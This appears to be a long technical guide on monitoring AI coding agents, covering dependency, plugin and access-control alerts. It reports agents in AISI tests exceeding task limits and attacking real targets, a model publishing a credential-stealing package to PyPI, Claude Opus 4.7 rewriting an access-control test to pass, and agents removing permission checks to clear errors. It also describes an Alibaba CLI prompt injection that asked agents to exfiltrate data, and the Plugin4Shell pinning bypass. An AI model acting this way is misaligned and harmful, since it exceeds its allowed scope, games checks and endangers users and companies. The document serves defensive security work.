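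The incident is weak evidence about how often agents behave this way. AISI saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, with models in configurations the public can't buy. AISI can't say how likely similar behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by exceeding the task's limits, but agents also exceeded them in some runs with correct instructions. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report adds that nobody had told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet.

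AISI also stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. The sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but it didn't protect anyone on the internet. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI ran the agents without network restrictions, but not at all surprised that they attacked real targets, given that the filters were off too.

These caveats matter less for what the incident shows about alerts, because the delay and the lucky trigger would be the same whether or not the agent thought it was in a simulation. AISI knows about these runs because one agent used Tor, and it could have missed an incident without such an obvious sign. AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour.

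AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, and now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access and added monitoring during tests, and was able to resume most evaluations. In November, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its network access. That guidance covers high-risk testing and excludes production systems, so companies that use coding agents for everyday work would have to adapt it.

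### When an approved destination sends the instructions

An allowlist controls where an agent can connect, but it can't make the responses safe. *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* ("Alibaba's command-line tool sent agents prompt injection"; Cornelißen, 2026) describes an incident from the night before 1 December 2026. A developer's agent had been using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool for about an hour to check storage, databases and billing when several of the company's servers stopped giving normal responses and returned instructions written for the agent.

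The 7,153-byte message asked for information that the queries didn't need. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the message requested the computer's login name, the developer's Git email address, the public IP address, the address of the code repository, and the agent's model, task, instructions and tools. Cornelißen adds that the message threatened to refuse further requests if the agent didn't comply.

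The developer sent nothing, and no evidence has emerged that any other agent did. The connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and the same message appeared when the developer used a different program that identified itself as the official tool. Those checks suggest the message came from the service, not a tampered copy of the tool. They come from one person's machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result, but Alibaba Cloud has confirmed that it sent such prompts.

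Alibaba Cloud called the message a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests. That doesn't fully explain what the developer saw, because the message also appeared after a single request. Alibaba Cloud separately documents an "AI Mode" for the tool, with an identifier that lets its services distinguish agents' calls from manual ones. It is unclear whether the identifier played any part in the December messages. The company says it will no longer return countermeasure information as prompts.

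The new-connection rule would have missed all of this. The agent was already using Alibaba Cloud, so the destination was not new. The message had instructions for the agent to send the information back to the same domain, which a level 2 company using Alibaba Cloud would have had on its allowlist. If the agent had sent the information with the official tool, the port and the process would not have been new either.

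A proxy that decrypts traffic could have detected the reply to the prompt. Cornelißen reports that the agent was supposed to send the information to an address under `/secure/`, which ordinary queries might never use. If the alert rule treats the first part of the path as part of the destination, the upload counts as a new connection even though the server is familiar. Applying this rule to every site would produce too many alerts, since ordinary websites have thousands of pages. It is more practical for the few cloud services that an agent uses in a predictable way, and only for requests that send data.

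## Alerts on vulnerable and malicious dependencies

A dependency can be dangerous because its developers made a mistake, an attacker put harmful code in it, or an AI model invented a package name that an attacker then registered. One alert can't cover all of these, because a company can look up a known mistake in a public database but has to infer malice from clues such as the package's age.

| Problem | What the check can use | What it misses |
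|---|---|---|
| A version with a published vulnerability | An advisory database that lists the affected versions | Flaws that nobody has reported yet |
| A package that an attacker has just made malicious | Release date, install scripts, changes of publisher, first use in the company | Harmful code that stays inactive for weeks |
| An invented name that an attacker has registered | Earlier failed installs of the same name, the package's age, similarity to a well-known name | An attacker's package that has existed for months |

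A vulnerable package does harm only if somebody exploits the flaw, usually once the product is in use, whereas a malicious package does harm as soon as its code runs, which may be on the developer's laptop while the agent is still working. Google Cloud reports that most of the widest-reaching supply chain compromises its analysts tracked in 2025 and early 2026 involved code repositories, dependencies and developer tools.

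### Comparing the lockfile before and after

The check starts from the lockfile because the manifest, the file in which developers list the packages they want, normally names only direct dependencies. A CSV library may need ten other packages, and the lockfile records those too. The check has five steps:

1. Take the lockfile from the main branch and the one from the agent's branch.
2. List every package and version that appears only in the agent's lockfile. An updated version counts as an addition, because it contains new code.
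3. Trace each indirect package to the direct dependency that needs it.
4. Look up each name and version in an advisory database. OSV, a free one, holds records of both vulnerabilities and malicious packages.
5. Rank the matches.

The comparison should include the download address and the fingerprint that the lockfile stores for each package. npm, the main registry and package manager for JavaScript, doesn't let publishers replace the contents of a released version. If the fingerprint changes but the version stays the same, someone may have pointed the lockfile at a different file.

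An agent that runs into a version conflict may delete the lockfile and generate a new one. That can update hundreds of packages at once, making a malicious one easy to overlook. The company should treat a regenerated lockfile as a separate event and ask the agent to repeat the change, updating only the packages it needs.

For vulnerabilities, the ranking depends on severity, known exploitation and whether the program can reach the flawed code. Severity usually comes from the advisory as a score from 0 to 10, which describes how bad the flaw could be in general. For known exploitation, CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, though many small libraries never appear in it. Reachability tools trace function calls from the company's own code into its dependencies. A simple rule could combine the three:

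```
URGENT  if attackers already exploit the flaw
        and the program may reach the flawed code

HIGH    if attackers already exploit the flaw,
        or severity is high or critical
        and the program may reach the flawed code

LOW     otherwise
```

"May reach" includes cases the tool can't determine, because some programs select which function to call only while running. A "can't reach" result can go out of date, because the agent's next edit might call the flawed function without changing the lockfile. The company therefore has to repeat this part of the check whenever the code changes.

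### Signs of a malicious package

An advisory database has no entry for a package that an attacker released this morning, so the check has to rely on indirect signs: the version is hours old, it has an install script that the previous version lacked, a different person published it, or nobody in the company has used the package before. Each sign is common among harmless packages, so an alert should normally require two or more.

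Two attacks in 2026 show why a new dependency that runs a script during build or installation is a useful warning sign. In August, an attacker with a maintainer's account released new versions of three packages for the programming language Rust. The Hacker News reports that the packages had 245 million downloads, and that the new versions added a dependency with a misspelled name, whose build script downloaded and ran a program during compilation. In March, attackers compromised Axios, a JavaScript package for making web requests. The New Zealand site Cyberoptic says they added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, whose install script gave them remote access to the machine.

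A check for a new publisher would have missed the Rust attack because the attacker used the maintainer's account. A check for packages the company had never used before would have worked better in both cases. A company might have relied on Axios for years, but it would not have used plain-crypto-js before.

### One lockfile change, from comparison to alert

Suppose the agent adds a library called `example-csv` for the export task. The library is four months old and harmless, but it accepts any 1.x version of another package, `example-quote`, so npm picks the newest. After comparing the lockfiles and looking up the release dates in the registry, the check might list these packages, all invented:

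```
added            version   needed by      released       install script
example-csv      2.1.0     the project    4 months ago   no
example-stream   3.0.1     example-csv    2 years ago    no
example-quote    1.4.2     example-csv    5 hours ago    yes, new
```

The manifest would show only the first line. The advisory lookup finds a flaw in `example-stream` and nothing on `example-quote`. The check then produces two alerts:

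```
HIGH  installation held
session 4417 (coding agent), owner t.hall
example-quote 1.4.2, needed by example-csv 2.1.0
   released 5 hours ago; first use in this company
   install script that version 1.4.1 did not have
   no advisory found
   alternative: version 1.4.1, released 8 months ago

LOW   fix before release
session 4417 (coding agent), owner t.hall
example-stream 3.0.1, needed by example-csv 2.1.0
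   high-severity flaw in reading compressed files
   the program only writes files
   fixed in version 3.0.4
```

A tool that ranked by advisory severity alone would have put `example-stream` at the top and left out `example-quote`. The analyst can read the new install script, or pin the version to 1.4.1 and let the agent continue. If the script is harmless, the company has lost a few minutes.

### When the check has to run

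Many companies check dependencies when someone opens or merges a pull request. That is soon enough for most vulnerable packages, because outsiders can't exploit the flaw until the product is deployed. The exceptions are packages that run during development, such as a flawed test server on a developer's laptop.

A check at merge comes too late to stop a malicious package from running. When the agent runs `npm install example-csv`, the install script in `example-quote` can start within seconds, with the developer's permissions. It can copy the keys in the home folder and send them away before the agent edits any files. An alert on the new connection may reveal the theft, but refusing the merge only keeps the package out of the product.

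The company therefore has to check the package before installing it. If the agent runs `npm install --package-lock-only`, npm writes a new lockfile without installing anything. The check can read that lockfile, and if it finds no problem, `npm ci` installs exactly the versions listed. A hook can require the agent to work in this order, but it won't stop an `npm install` inside a setup script. A private registry that supplies every download also covers scripts, and it can withhold versions that are only a few hours old.

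From version 12, npm, which GitHub owns, also blocks install scripts by default unless the user has approved them, and it blocks dependencies that come from a Git repository or a web address instead of the registry. This blocks the fastest way for a malicious package to run code, but harmful code elsewhere in the package can still run when the program loads it. That may be only a minute later, when a coding agent runs the tests. Some popular packages need their install scripts, so an agent may also approve one to get past an error. Any such approval should raise an alert.

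### Vulnerable versions in agents' pull requests

The best evidence on how agents choose versions comes from *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026), which examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. Agents wrote 33,596 of the pull requests and people wrote 6,618. For each added or updated package, the researchers checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public when the pull request was opened.

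| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a fixed version already existed | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Of these, the fix needed a major upgrade | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents introduced 98 more vulnerable versions than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. But the researchers don't know whether the two groups had similar tasks. Human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two for agents, so many of the human ones may have been bulk updates meant to remove old vulnerabilities. Of the vulnerabilities people introduced, 23.3% were critical, compared with 12.0% for agents.

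A fixed version of the vulnerable dependency usually existed, so the alert should name it, and the agent can often make the change itself. But more than a third of the vulnerable versions that agents chose needed a major upgrade, which can break the program, so the agent has to rerun the tests. Singla and colleagues looked only at manifests, so their figures leave out flaws in indirect dependencies, which a lockfile check would also report.

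The number of alerts depends on how often agents add packages, and estimates differ widely. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of agents' pull requests added a new library. At that rate, a company that merges 200 agent pull requests a week would see two or three with a new direct dependency, few enough to review individually. In Singla and colleagues' data, additions made up 45% of the agents' 53,277 dependency changes, or about 24,000. A few pull requests that set up whole projects might account for many of these, and the two studies probably also count additions differently. A company should measure its own rate before deciding to review every new package by hand.

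### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask several models programming questions, collect the invented names, and register malicious packages under them. Anyone who later gets the same suggestion and installs the package runs the attacker's code. Researchers call this slopsquatting.

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models, released between mid-2023 and mid-2024, write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

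In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 answers. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek's model, the only one with downloadable weights, was no worse than the rest. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of four AI companies.

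Attackers don't always take an available name. Churilov's list of shared names was public by accident for about six months, which allowed a test of whether attackers would use it. By November, someone had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in each group. The test was small and could have detected only a large effect. At least one of the 25 new packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had already found and removed malware.

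These rates probably overstate the risk from coding agents, because Churilov's models answered a single question without being able to search a registry. An agent that tries to install an invented name gets an error and can correct itself. The rates could also be too low if the questions were in the models' training data. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that the rate also depends on the prompt. Models that run on a developer's own computer invented names at a rate of 0% to 10% on routine prompts, but 40% to 73% on prompts designed to elicit invented names.

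Checking whether a package exists stops working once an attacker registers the name, because the installation then succeeds instead of failing harmlessly. Failed installations are therefore worth recording. If an agent asks for a package that doesn't exist, the company can block the name until somebody has looked into it, so that an attacker who registers it later gains nothing. Raj and Sahu add a second check, a classifier that judges existing packages by ten features of their names and registry records. Similarity to real names is another useful sign, since 54 of Churilov's 104 shared names were one character away from a registered package.

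The check has to use the name the agent installs, which can differ from the name in the code. For example, Python programs load the image library OpenCV with `import cv2`, but developers install it as `opencv-python`. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct import names as invented, and removing these and other errors lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth. An alert rule with the same fault would keep flagging correct code.

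Models can also invent version numbers. *AI Insights*, the UK government's guidance, warns that attackers could supply malicious code under an invented version. This is harder than registering an unused package name, because only someone who controls a package can release a new version of it. An invented version usually causes an error.

A model has also published a malicious package under a missing package's name. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a cyber security test, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a Python package that didn't exist. Believing it was in a simulation, the model wrote a package that stole credentials and published it under that name on PyPI, the real Python registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One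 was a security company's scanner, which exposed its own credentials.

### The agent's own plugins

Coding agents have their own dependencies. Plugins give an agent new tools and instructions, and extensions connect it to the developer's code editor. These plugins and extensions rarely appear in a project's lockfile, so a company that checks only lockfiles will miss most of them. Red Hat (2026) notes that every part of a Claude Code plugin has all of the user's permissions. If a plugin isn't pinned to a specific version, reinstalling it fetches whatever code is in its repository at that moment.

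Plugin marketplaces responded to this risk by pinning plugins to a reviewed snapshot of their code. The marketplace records the snapshot's commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies it. In September 2026 the security company AIR showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't enforce the pin. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that these agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked which code they received.

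*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a way to bypass pinning a plugin to a commit hash. Git, the version control system that stores the code, allows almost any branch name, including one that looks like a commit hash. Someone who controls a plugin's repository can create a branch named after the pinned hash, put different code in it and make it the default. When the agent requests the hash, Git returns the branch instead of the commit. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that it has installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a related flaw that involved a different branch name.

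According to Trent, Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin without any action by the user. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google had decided to retire Gemini CLI without a fix. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace and so gains from distrust of the others, but the fixes by Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real. Companies can apply the missing check themselves by comparing the commit each plugin is running with the pinned hash and raising an alert if they differ.

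For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace for Cursor, an AI code editor, offered a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor reported in its *Security notice* that at most 5,000 users were affected. The extension sent details of the computer to an attacker, added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in, and tried to open a lasting remote connection. The connection attempt failed on most machines because the extension lacked administrator rights.

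Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company. Anthropic's account wasn't involved. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor's explanation that the attacker later used another stolen credential to place the copies directly in the marketplace's cache. An alert rule for new publishers would not have been triggered, because the extension still appeared under Anthropic's name. Comparing the file's fingerprint with that of Anthropic's official release would have revealed the change.

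Responding to an alert about a malicious plugin should involve more than uninstalling it. The Cursor extension's scripts kept running after users removed the extension. Trent describes malware, spread through infected packages, that adds a command to Claude Code's settings to rerun itself whenever a session starts. Whoever handles the alert has to check the agent's settings and the computer's startup programs, and replace any credentials the plugin could have read.

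### The NCSC's advice and how quickly to update

The NCSC's *Software supply chain attacks* (2026), a blog post of 4 June, asks organisations to check their dependencies. ITPro's *NCSC urges organizations to shore up supply chain security practices* lists the main recommendations:

- Pause automatic updates where a package may be compromised.
- Have a person review and approve new dependencies, versions and updates.
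- Replace any credentials that may have been exposed.
- Require multi-factor authentication for developer and registry accounts.
- Use private or trusted registries where appropriate.

The NCSC warns in particular about install scripts, which let a malicious package run and spread before anyone has approved it. It considers Node.js (a system for running JavaScript), Python and Rust especially exposed, because programs written with them rely heavily on outside packages.

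The NCSC's advice on agents doesn't include an alert for when an agent adds a package. The recommendation for human approval partly fills this gap, but reviewing every package by hand would be hard to sustain because one new library can bring in dozens of others. The lockfile check makes human approval more practical by sending a person only the packages that are new to the company or look suspicious.

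Private registries help too, but a company shouldn't exempt its own packages from the check. Trent describes an intrusion that Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked a developer's AI assistant, which then recommended a poisoned Python package. A worm then spread to roughly 100 of the company's internal repositories and infected one of the company's own packages, which caused a second round of infections.

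The NCSC also advises organisations to balance fast patching against slow updating. Waiting gives researchers and automated scanners time to find malicious code in a new release, but it leaves the product open to attack if the release fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The security vendor Datadog Security Labs found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

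A company can treat routine updates and security fixes differently. Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing a routine update, but it still proposes security fixes at once. This is a sensible default, because few routine updates are urgent. The exemption for security fixes should depend on a published advisory that names the fixed version, because an attacker could write "security fix" in the release notes of a malicious version.

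Since June 2026, Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, has waited two hours before automatically updating extensions, according to The Hacker News. The malicious extension in Cursor's marketplace was available for 11 hours, so a two-hour delay would have ended long before its removal. A three-day delay would have been enough, provided the company counted from when it first saw the file rather than from the release date, which an attacker who can replace a file on a marketplace may also be able to change.

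Dependabot's delay applies only to the updates it proposes. An agent that runs `npm install` can still get a version released minutes ago, unless the private registry or the package manager enforces the same delay. An agent may also respond to a vulnerability alert by updating every package in the project, which fixes one flaw but brings in dozens of new releases. An agent's security fix should change the lockfile only for the affected package and its dependencies, and a person should review any other change.

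## Alerts on changes to authentication and access-control code

Authentication checks who a user is, and authorisation checks what that user may do. In the CSV export, the first check confirms that the user is logged in as a particular member of staff, and the second confirms that they are an administrator. An agent can weaken either check by editing a line of the company's own code, without changing cloud permissions or adding a package, in which case none of the other alerts would fire.

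| Code | A small edit that weakens it |
|---|---|
| Login | Accepting a fixed test password |
| Sessions, which keep a visitor logged in | Leaving a session valid after the visitor logs out |
| Tokens, which programs present instead of a password | Reading a token without checking its signature |
| Password resets | Letting a reset link work more than once |
| Permission checks | Requiring any login where the page used to require an administrator |
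| Cryptographic settings | Turning off certificate checks to get past a connection error |

An agent could have a plausible reason for each of these edits, usually that it clears an error message. But an access-control flaw can cause harm that continues after the flaw is fixed. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenReview, a site that many machine-learning conferences use for peer review. In November 2025 it exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers restored the earlier scores, but they couldn't make the reviewers anonymous again. Duarte and colleagues don't link the flaw to an AI agent.

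### Why every test can pass

Most tests check that a feature works for the people who should have it. If an agent removes the administrator check from the export, administrators can still download the file, so the test passes. A test would fail only if somebody had written one to check that the application refuses to let a customer download the file.

Functional tests can miss some flaws in authentication code. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked an agent to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. The agent's version passed all the functional tests, but it returned an answer immediately when an account had no usable password. An attacker could therefore work out which usernames exist by timing the responses. The secure version runs a dummy check first, so that every answer takes about the same time.

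A test that checks for a refusal can also pass for the wrong reason. In one task from *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, a settings change needed both the current version number and an unused one-time code. The agent's program didn't properly reject used codes, but the test still passed because an out-of-date version number triggered the expected error. Such a test should use a request that is valid except for the condition being tested.

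Agents sometimes change a failing test instead of fixing the code. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a program whose documentation said it denied unknown users all permissions, but whose code gave them an administrator's permissions. A test caught the error. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't edit the program, and in both of its first two runs it left the test alone and reported the bug. The researchers then gave it a note from ten earlier tasks in which the right answer had been to fix an outdated test. In both runs with the note, the agent rewrote the test to allow an unknown user to delete things. Four runs are too few to show how common this is, but a company can easily detect such edits by raising an alert whenever an agent changes or deletes a test that checks that access is denied.

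### Three ways to detect a change

A path rule lists the files that contain security code and names the people who must approve changes to them. On GitHub, the list goes in a file called CODEOWNERS:

```
/app/auth/             @acme/security
/app/permissions.py    @acme/security
/tests/auth/           @acme/security
/.github/CODEOWNERS    @acme/security
```

The last line covers the list itself, so an agent can't remove the other lines without review. A path rule takes little time to set up, costs almost nothing to run and works in any programming language. But it fires on harmless edits, such as a corrected comment, and it misses changes to any check outside the listed files. This gap is serious in web applications, where the permission check often sits next to the code for each page.

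A structural rule compares the checks that guard each function before and after a change, and reports any that have disappeared or changed. It works in any folder and ignores comments and formatting. Somebody has to describe what the checks look like, because frameworks differ and many companies write their own checks. The rule can't report a missing check on a function that never had one. It can also miss a check that keeps its name but does less. If an agent edits `admin_required` so that any member of staff passes, the code for the pages that use it doesn't change. The path rule would catch that edit if `admin_required` is in a listed file.

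A language model can read the change and judge what it allows. Of the three methods, only this one could notice, without a rule written for the purpose, that a database query no longer limits customers to their own invoices. Each review costs money and takes time, and the model can overlook or misunderstand a flaw. Its answer may also differ between runs.

### One change under each method

Suppose the CSV export is already in service, and the developer asks the agent to add a preview of the first 20 rows. The export test fails because the test program isn't logged in. The agent removes the check to make the test pass, then copies the export function, now without its check, to build the preview:

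```
  # app/reports/export.py
  @app.get("/admin/customers/export")
- @admin_required
  def export_customers():
      return csv_file(all_customers())

+ @app.get("/admin/customers/preview")
+ def preview_customers():
+     return first_rows(all_customers(), 20)
```

Anyone on the internet can now download the customer list from one address and read part of it at the other. The path rule misses both changes, because `app/reports/` isn't on the list. The structural rule catches the removed line:

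```
HIGH  permission check removed
session 4417 (coding agent), owner t.hall
app/reports/export.py, export_customers
   before: admin_required
   after:  none
```

It reports nothing about the preview because there is no earlier version to compare it with. The company could raise an alert on every new page that lacks a check, but login and home pages are meant to be public, and some applications apply one check to a whole group of pages. Duarte and colleagues point out that whether a check is missing depends on the whole application, not on any one line.

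To catch the preview reliably, the company needs a list of every route (an address that the application answers) with the permission each one requires. A program then compares the list with a test copy of the application:

```
for each route in the application:

    if the route is not on the permissions list
        alert HIGH "no permission recorded"
    else if a visitor without the required permission gets in
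        alert CRITICAL
```

Most web frameworks can print their own routes. The program requests each one while logged out, then again as an ordinary customer:

| Route | Required permission | Logged-out visitor | Customer | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/login` | None | Allowed | Allowed | None |
| `/admin/customers` | Administrator | Refused | Refused | None |
| `/admin/customers/export` | Administrator | Allowed | Allowed | CRITICAL |
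| `/admin/customers/preview` | Not recorded | Allowed | Allowed | HIGH |

An agent could silence the last alert by adding the preview to the list as a public page. The path rule should therefore cover the permissions list, so that a security reviewer sees every edit to it. A line that makes a page of customer data public is much easier to question than a missing line of code.

The comparison has two weak points. First, a list of roles can't express ownership, such as a customer's right to open their own invoices but nobody else's. To test that, the program needs two customer accounts that each try to open the other's records. Second, the comparison misses anything the server answers that isn't on the list. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes an old flaw in the home automation program Home Assistant, which published its error log as a static file. The server sent static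 files without checking for a login, so anyone on the network could read the log. A list that covered only page functions would have left out the log.

### Using a model to check every route

Many companies have never written down which permission each page requires. Duarte and colleagues built ABSENTIA, a system that infers these requirements from the code. Agents first map the application's routes and the code behind each one. A separate agent then lists what each route should guarantee and tries to describe a request that would break a guarantee. For example, if an invoice should go only to the account that owns it, the agent looks for a request that would return another account's invoice.

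The researchers tested ABSENTIA on 30 published access-control flaws in 25 open-source applications. Fifteen of the flaws let a user reach another person's data by supplying its identifier, and 10 were missing permission checks.

| Method | Flaws found, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| CodeQL, a rule-based scanner | 0 |
| Semgrep, a rule-based scanner | 0 |
| One agent told to audit the whole application | 3 |
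| ABSENTIA, using the same model | 19 |

The applications had a median of 220 routes, and the single agent usually stopped long before it had read them all. In 24 of the 30 runs, it declared itself finished after using far fewer steps than the researchers allowed. Semgrep reported 6,398 problems across the 30 tests, but none was the flaw being tested. Both scanners applied general rules to whole applications, so their score of zero doesn't show how well a company's own rule for detecting removed checks would work.

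ABSENTIA also produces many false alarms. It made about 77 reports per application, and a security researcher who checked a sample confirmed only 42% of them. A run cost a median of $44 in model fees, and up to $316 for the largest application. After a code change, ABSENTIA can reuse its results for routes that don't depend on the changed files. It could do this for a median of 37% of routes, but for none in 8 of the 30 cases, because the change affected a file that most routes depend on. A company could check the affected routes whenever an agent opens a pull request, and run the full audit less often.

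### Moltbook's exposed database

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents talk to each other. In February 2026 the security company Wiz found that a misconfigured database let outsiders read and change the site's data. According to *Cyber* (2026), an article from the UK accountancy body ICAEW, the flaw exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. The site's owner, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that he "didn't write one line of code".

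If nobody had ever set access rules on the database, no check was removed, so a structural rule had nothing to report. A list of the website's routes might not have helped either, since it doesn't cover direct connections to the database. The company should include its databases and file stores in the test, and try to read and change a record in each while logged out. It's unclear from ICAEW's account whether an AI model or a person chose the faulty settings, but the test would find the problem either way.

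### How often agents write insecure code

An early benchmark, *BAXBENCH* (2025), gave models 392 tasks, each to write the server side of a small application. It ran functional tests on each server and then attacked it. Even the leading models of the time couldn't reliably write a server that was both correct and secure.

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, SusVibes, is closer to what coding agents do. It contains 186 feature requests for real open-source projects, covering 79 types of weakness. A human programmer had once written each feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again, describing what it should do without mentioning the vulnerability. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another checked whether the vulnerability was back.

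Endor Labs, which sells security tools, runs an extended version with 200 tasks and publishes the scores in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports the company's results from September 2026.

| Source | Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
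| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| Endor Labs, April 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| Haynes, September 2026 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Haynes, September 2026 | Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |

Agents have improved quickly, but even with Fable 5.1, 57% of the solutions that passed every functional test still contained the vulnerability. Endor Labs removes solutions that a model appears to have memorised from the published fix. This lowered Claude Opus 5's security score from 46.4%, which would have beaten Fable 5.1, to 32.4%.

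The benchmark includes only features that a person once got wrong, and it covers many weaknesses besides access control, so its scores don't mean that 57% of agents' everyday changes are insecure. They also can't show that agents are worse than people, because the original programmers failed every task by definition.

Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues did this with Claude 4 Sonnet, the share of secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share of working ones fell slightly. Newer models may respond better, but companies shouldn't rely on a line such as "write secure code" in the agent's instructions instead of a check.

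Studies of real pull requests give a better idea of how often these alerts might fire. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the agent-written pull requests that Singla and colleagues studied and confirmed that 1,293, or about 4%, concerned security. At that rate, a company that merges 200 agent pull requests a week would have about eight security-related ones to review. Reviewers took longer over these pull requests than over others and merged a smaller share of them.

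Siddiq and colleagues searched for security terms in titles and descriptions. A pull request called "Add export preview" that also removed a permission check wouldn't have matched and probably wouldn't have received the extra scrutiny. Alerts have to be based on the changed code because titles often don't mention such changes.

Agents also write passwords and keys directly into code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found signs of this in 3.3% of Claude Code's pull requests, 2.2% of people's, and 0.5% of those from Codex and Cursor. The products may have been used for different kinds of work, so the gap doesn't prove that one is less likely to make this mistake. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) analysed 170 failures by agents and found 10 with a signing key, token or password in the generated code. A signing key is especially dangerous because anyone who can read the code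 may be able to forge a login token. Secret scanners find many hardcoded passwords and keys with simple pattern rules, so a company doesn't need a model to detect those.

### What AI review has found

In 2026, teams from nine UK government organisations scanned their public code with frontier models in weekly sessions over a month, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding. The most serious flaws would have let attackers bypass a login, read data or run their own programs. The teams fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

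One critical flaw was a missing check in an automated GitHub workflow. The workflow started when somebody posted a comment, so the usual protections against unknown contributors, which covered pull requests, did not apply. An outsider could run code on the build server by posting a specially structured comment, and might then have stolen the secrets stored there.

The £13,000 doesn't include staff time, which was probably the larger cost. One team passed each repository through six AI stages, each testing the findings of the one before, and a person still checked every line. Some of the 407 weaknesses were already known. The case study doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that how teams organised the work mattered more than which model they used. Duarte and colleagues' results support this, since the same model found 3 flaws or 19 depending on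 how they directed it.

The government teams scanned whole repositories, but an alert on an agent's pull request requires judging a single change. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* by giving eight models 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into large projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models could read the code and the commit message but had no hint of the flaw.

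Grok 4.6 did best, finding 78.1% of the flaws, and MiniMax M3 found 32.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0% at an estimated $0.44 and 1.4 minutes per change, which makes it cheap enough to run on every pull request. These projects are written in C, C++ and Rust, so the results may not carry over to web applications. The models were also weaker on logic errors, which include missing permission checks. On average they found about half of these, compared with nearly three in four of the memory errors.

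In 68% of the misses, the model had reported a problem in the right file but explained it wrongly. So if a model flags `export.py` and its explanation is wrong, the analyst should still check who can open the page before closing the alert.

### When a model can check the change and when a person must

AWS's framework for coding agents, *Balancing speed and safety*, combines fixed rules, AI models and human reviewers, both while the agent is writing code and before that code reaches production. The fixed rules cover requirements a company can state exactly, such as a ban on passwords in code. AI models check whether a change fits its purpose, and human reviewers make decisions about risk.

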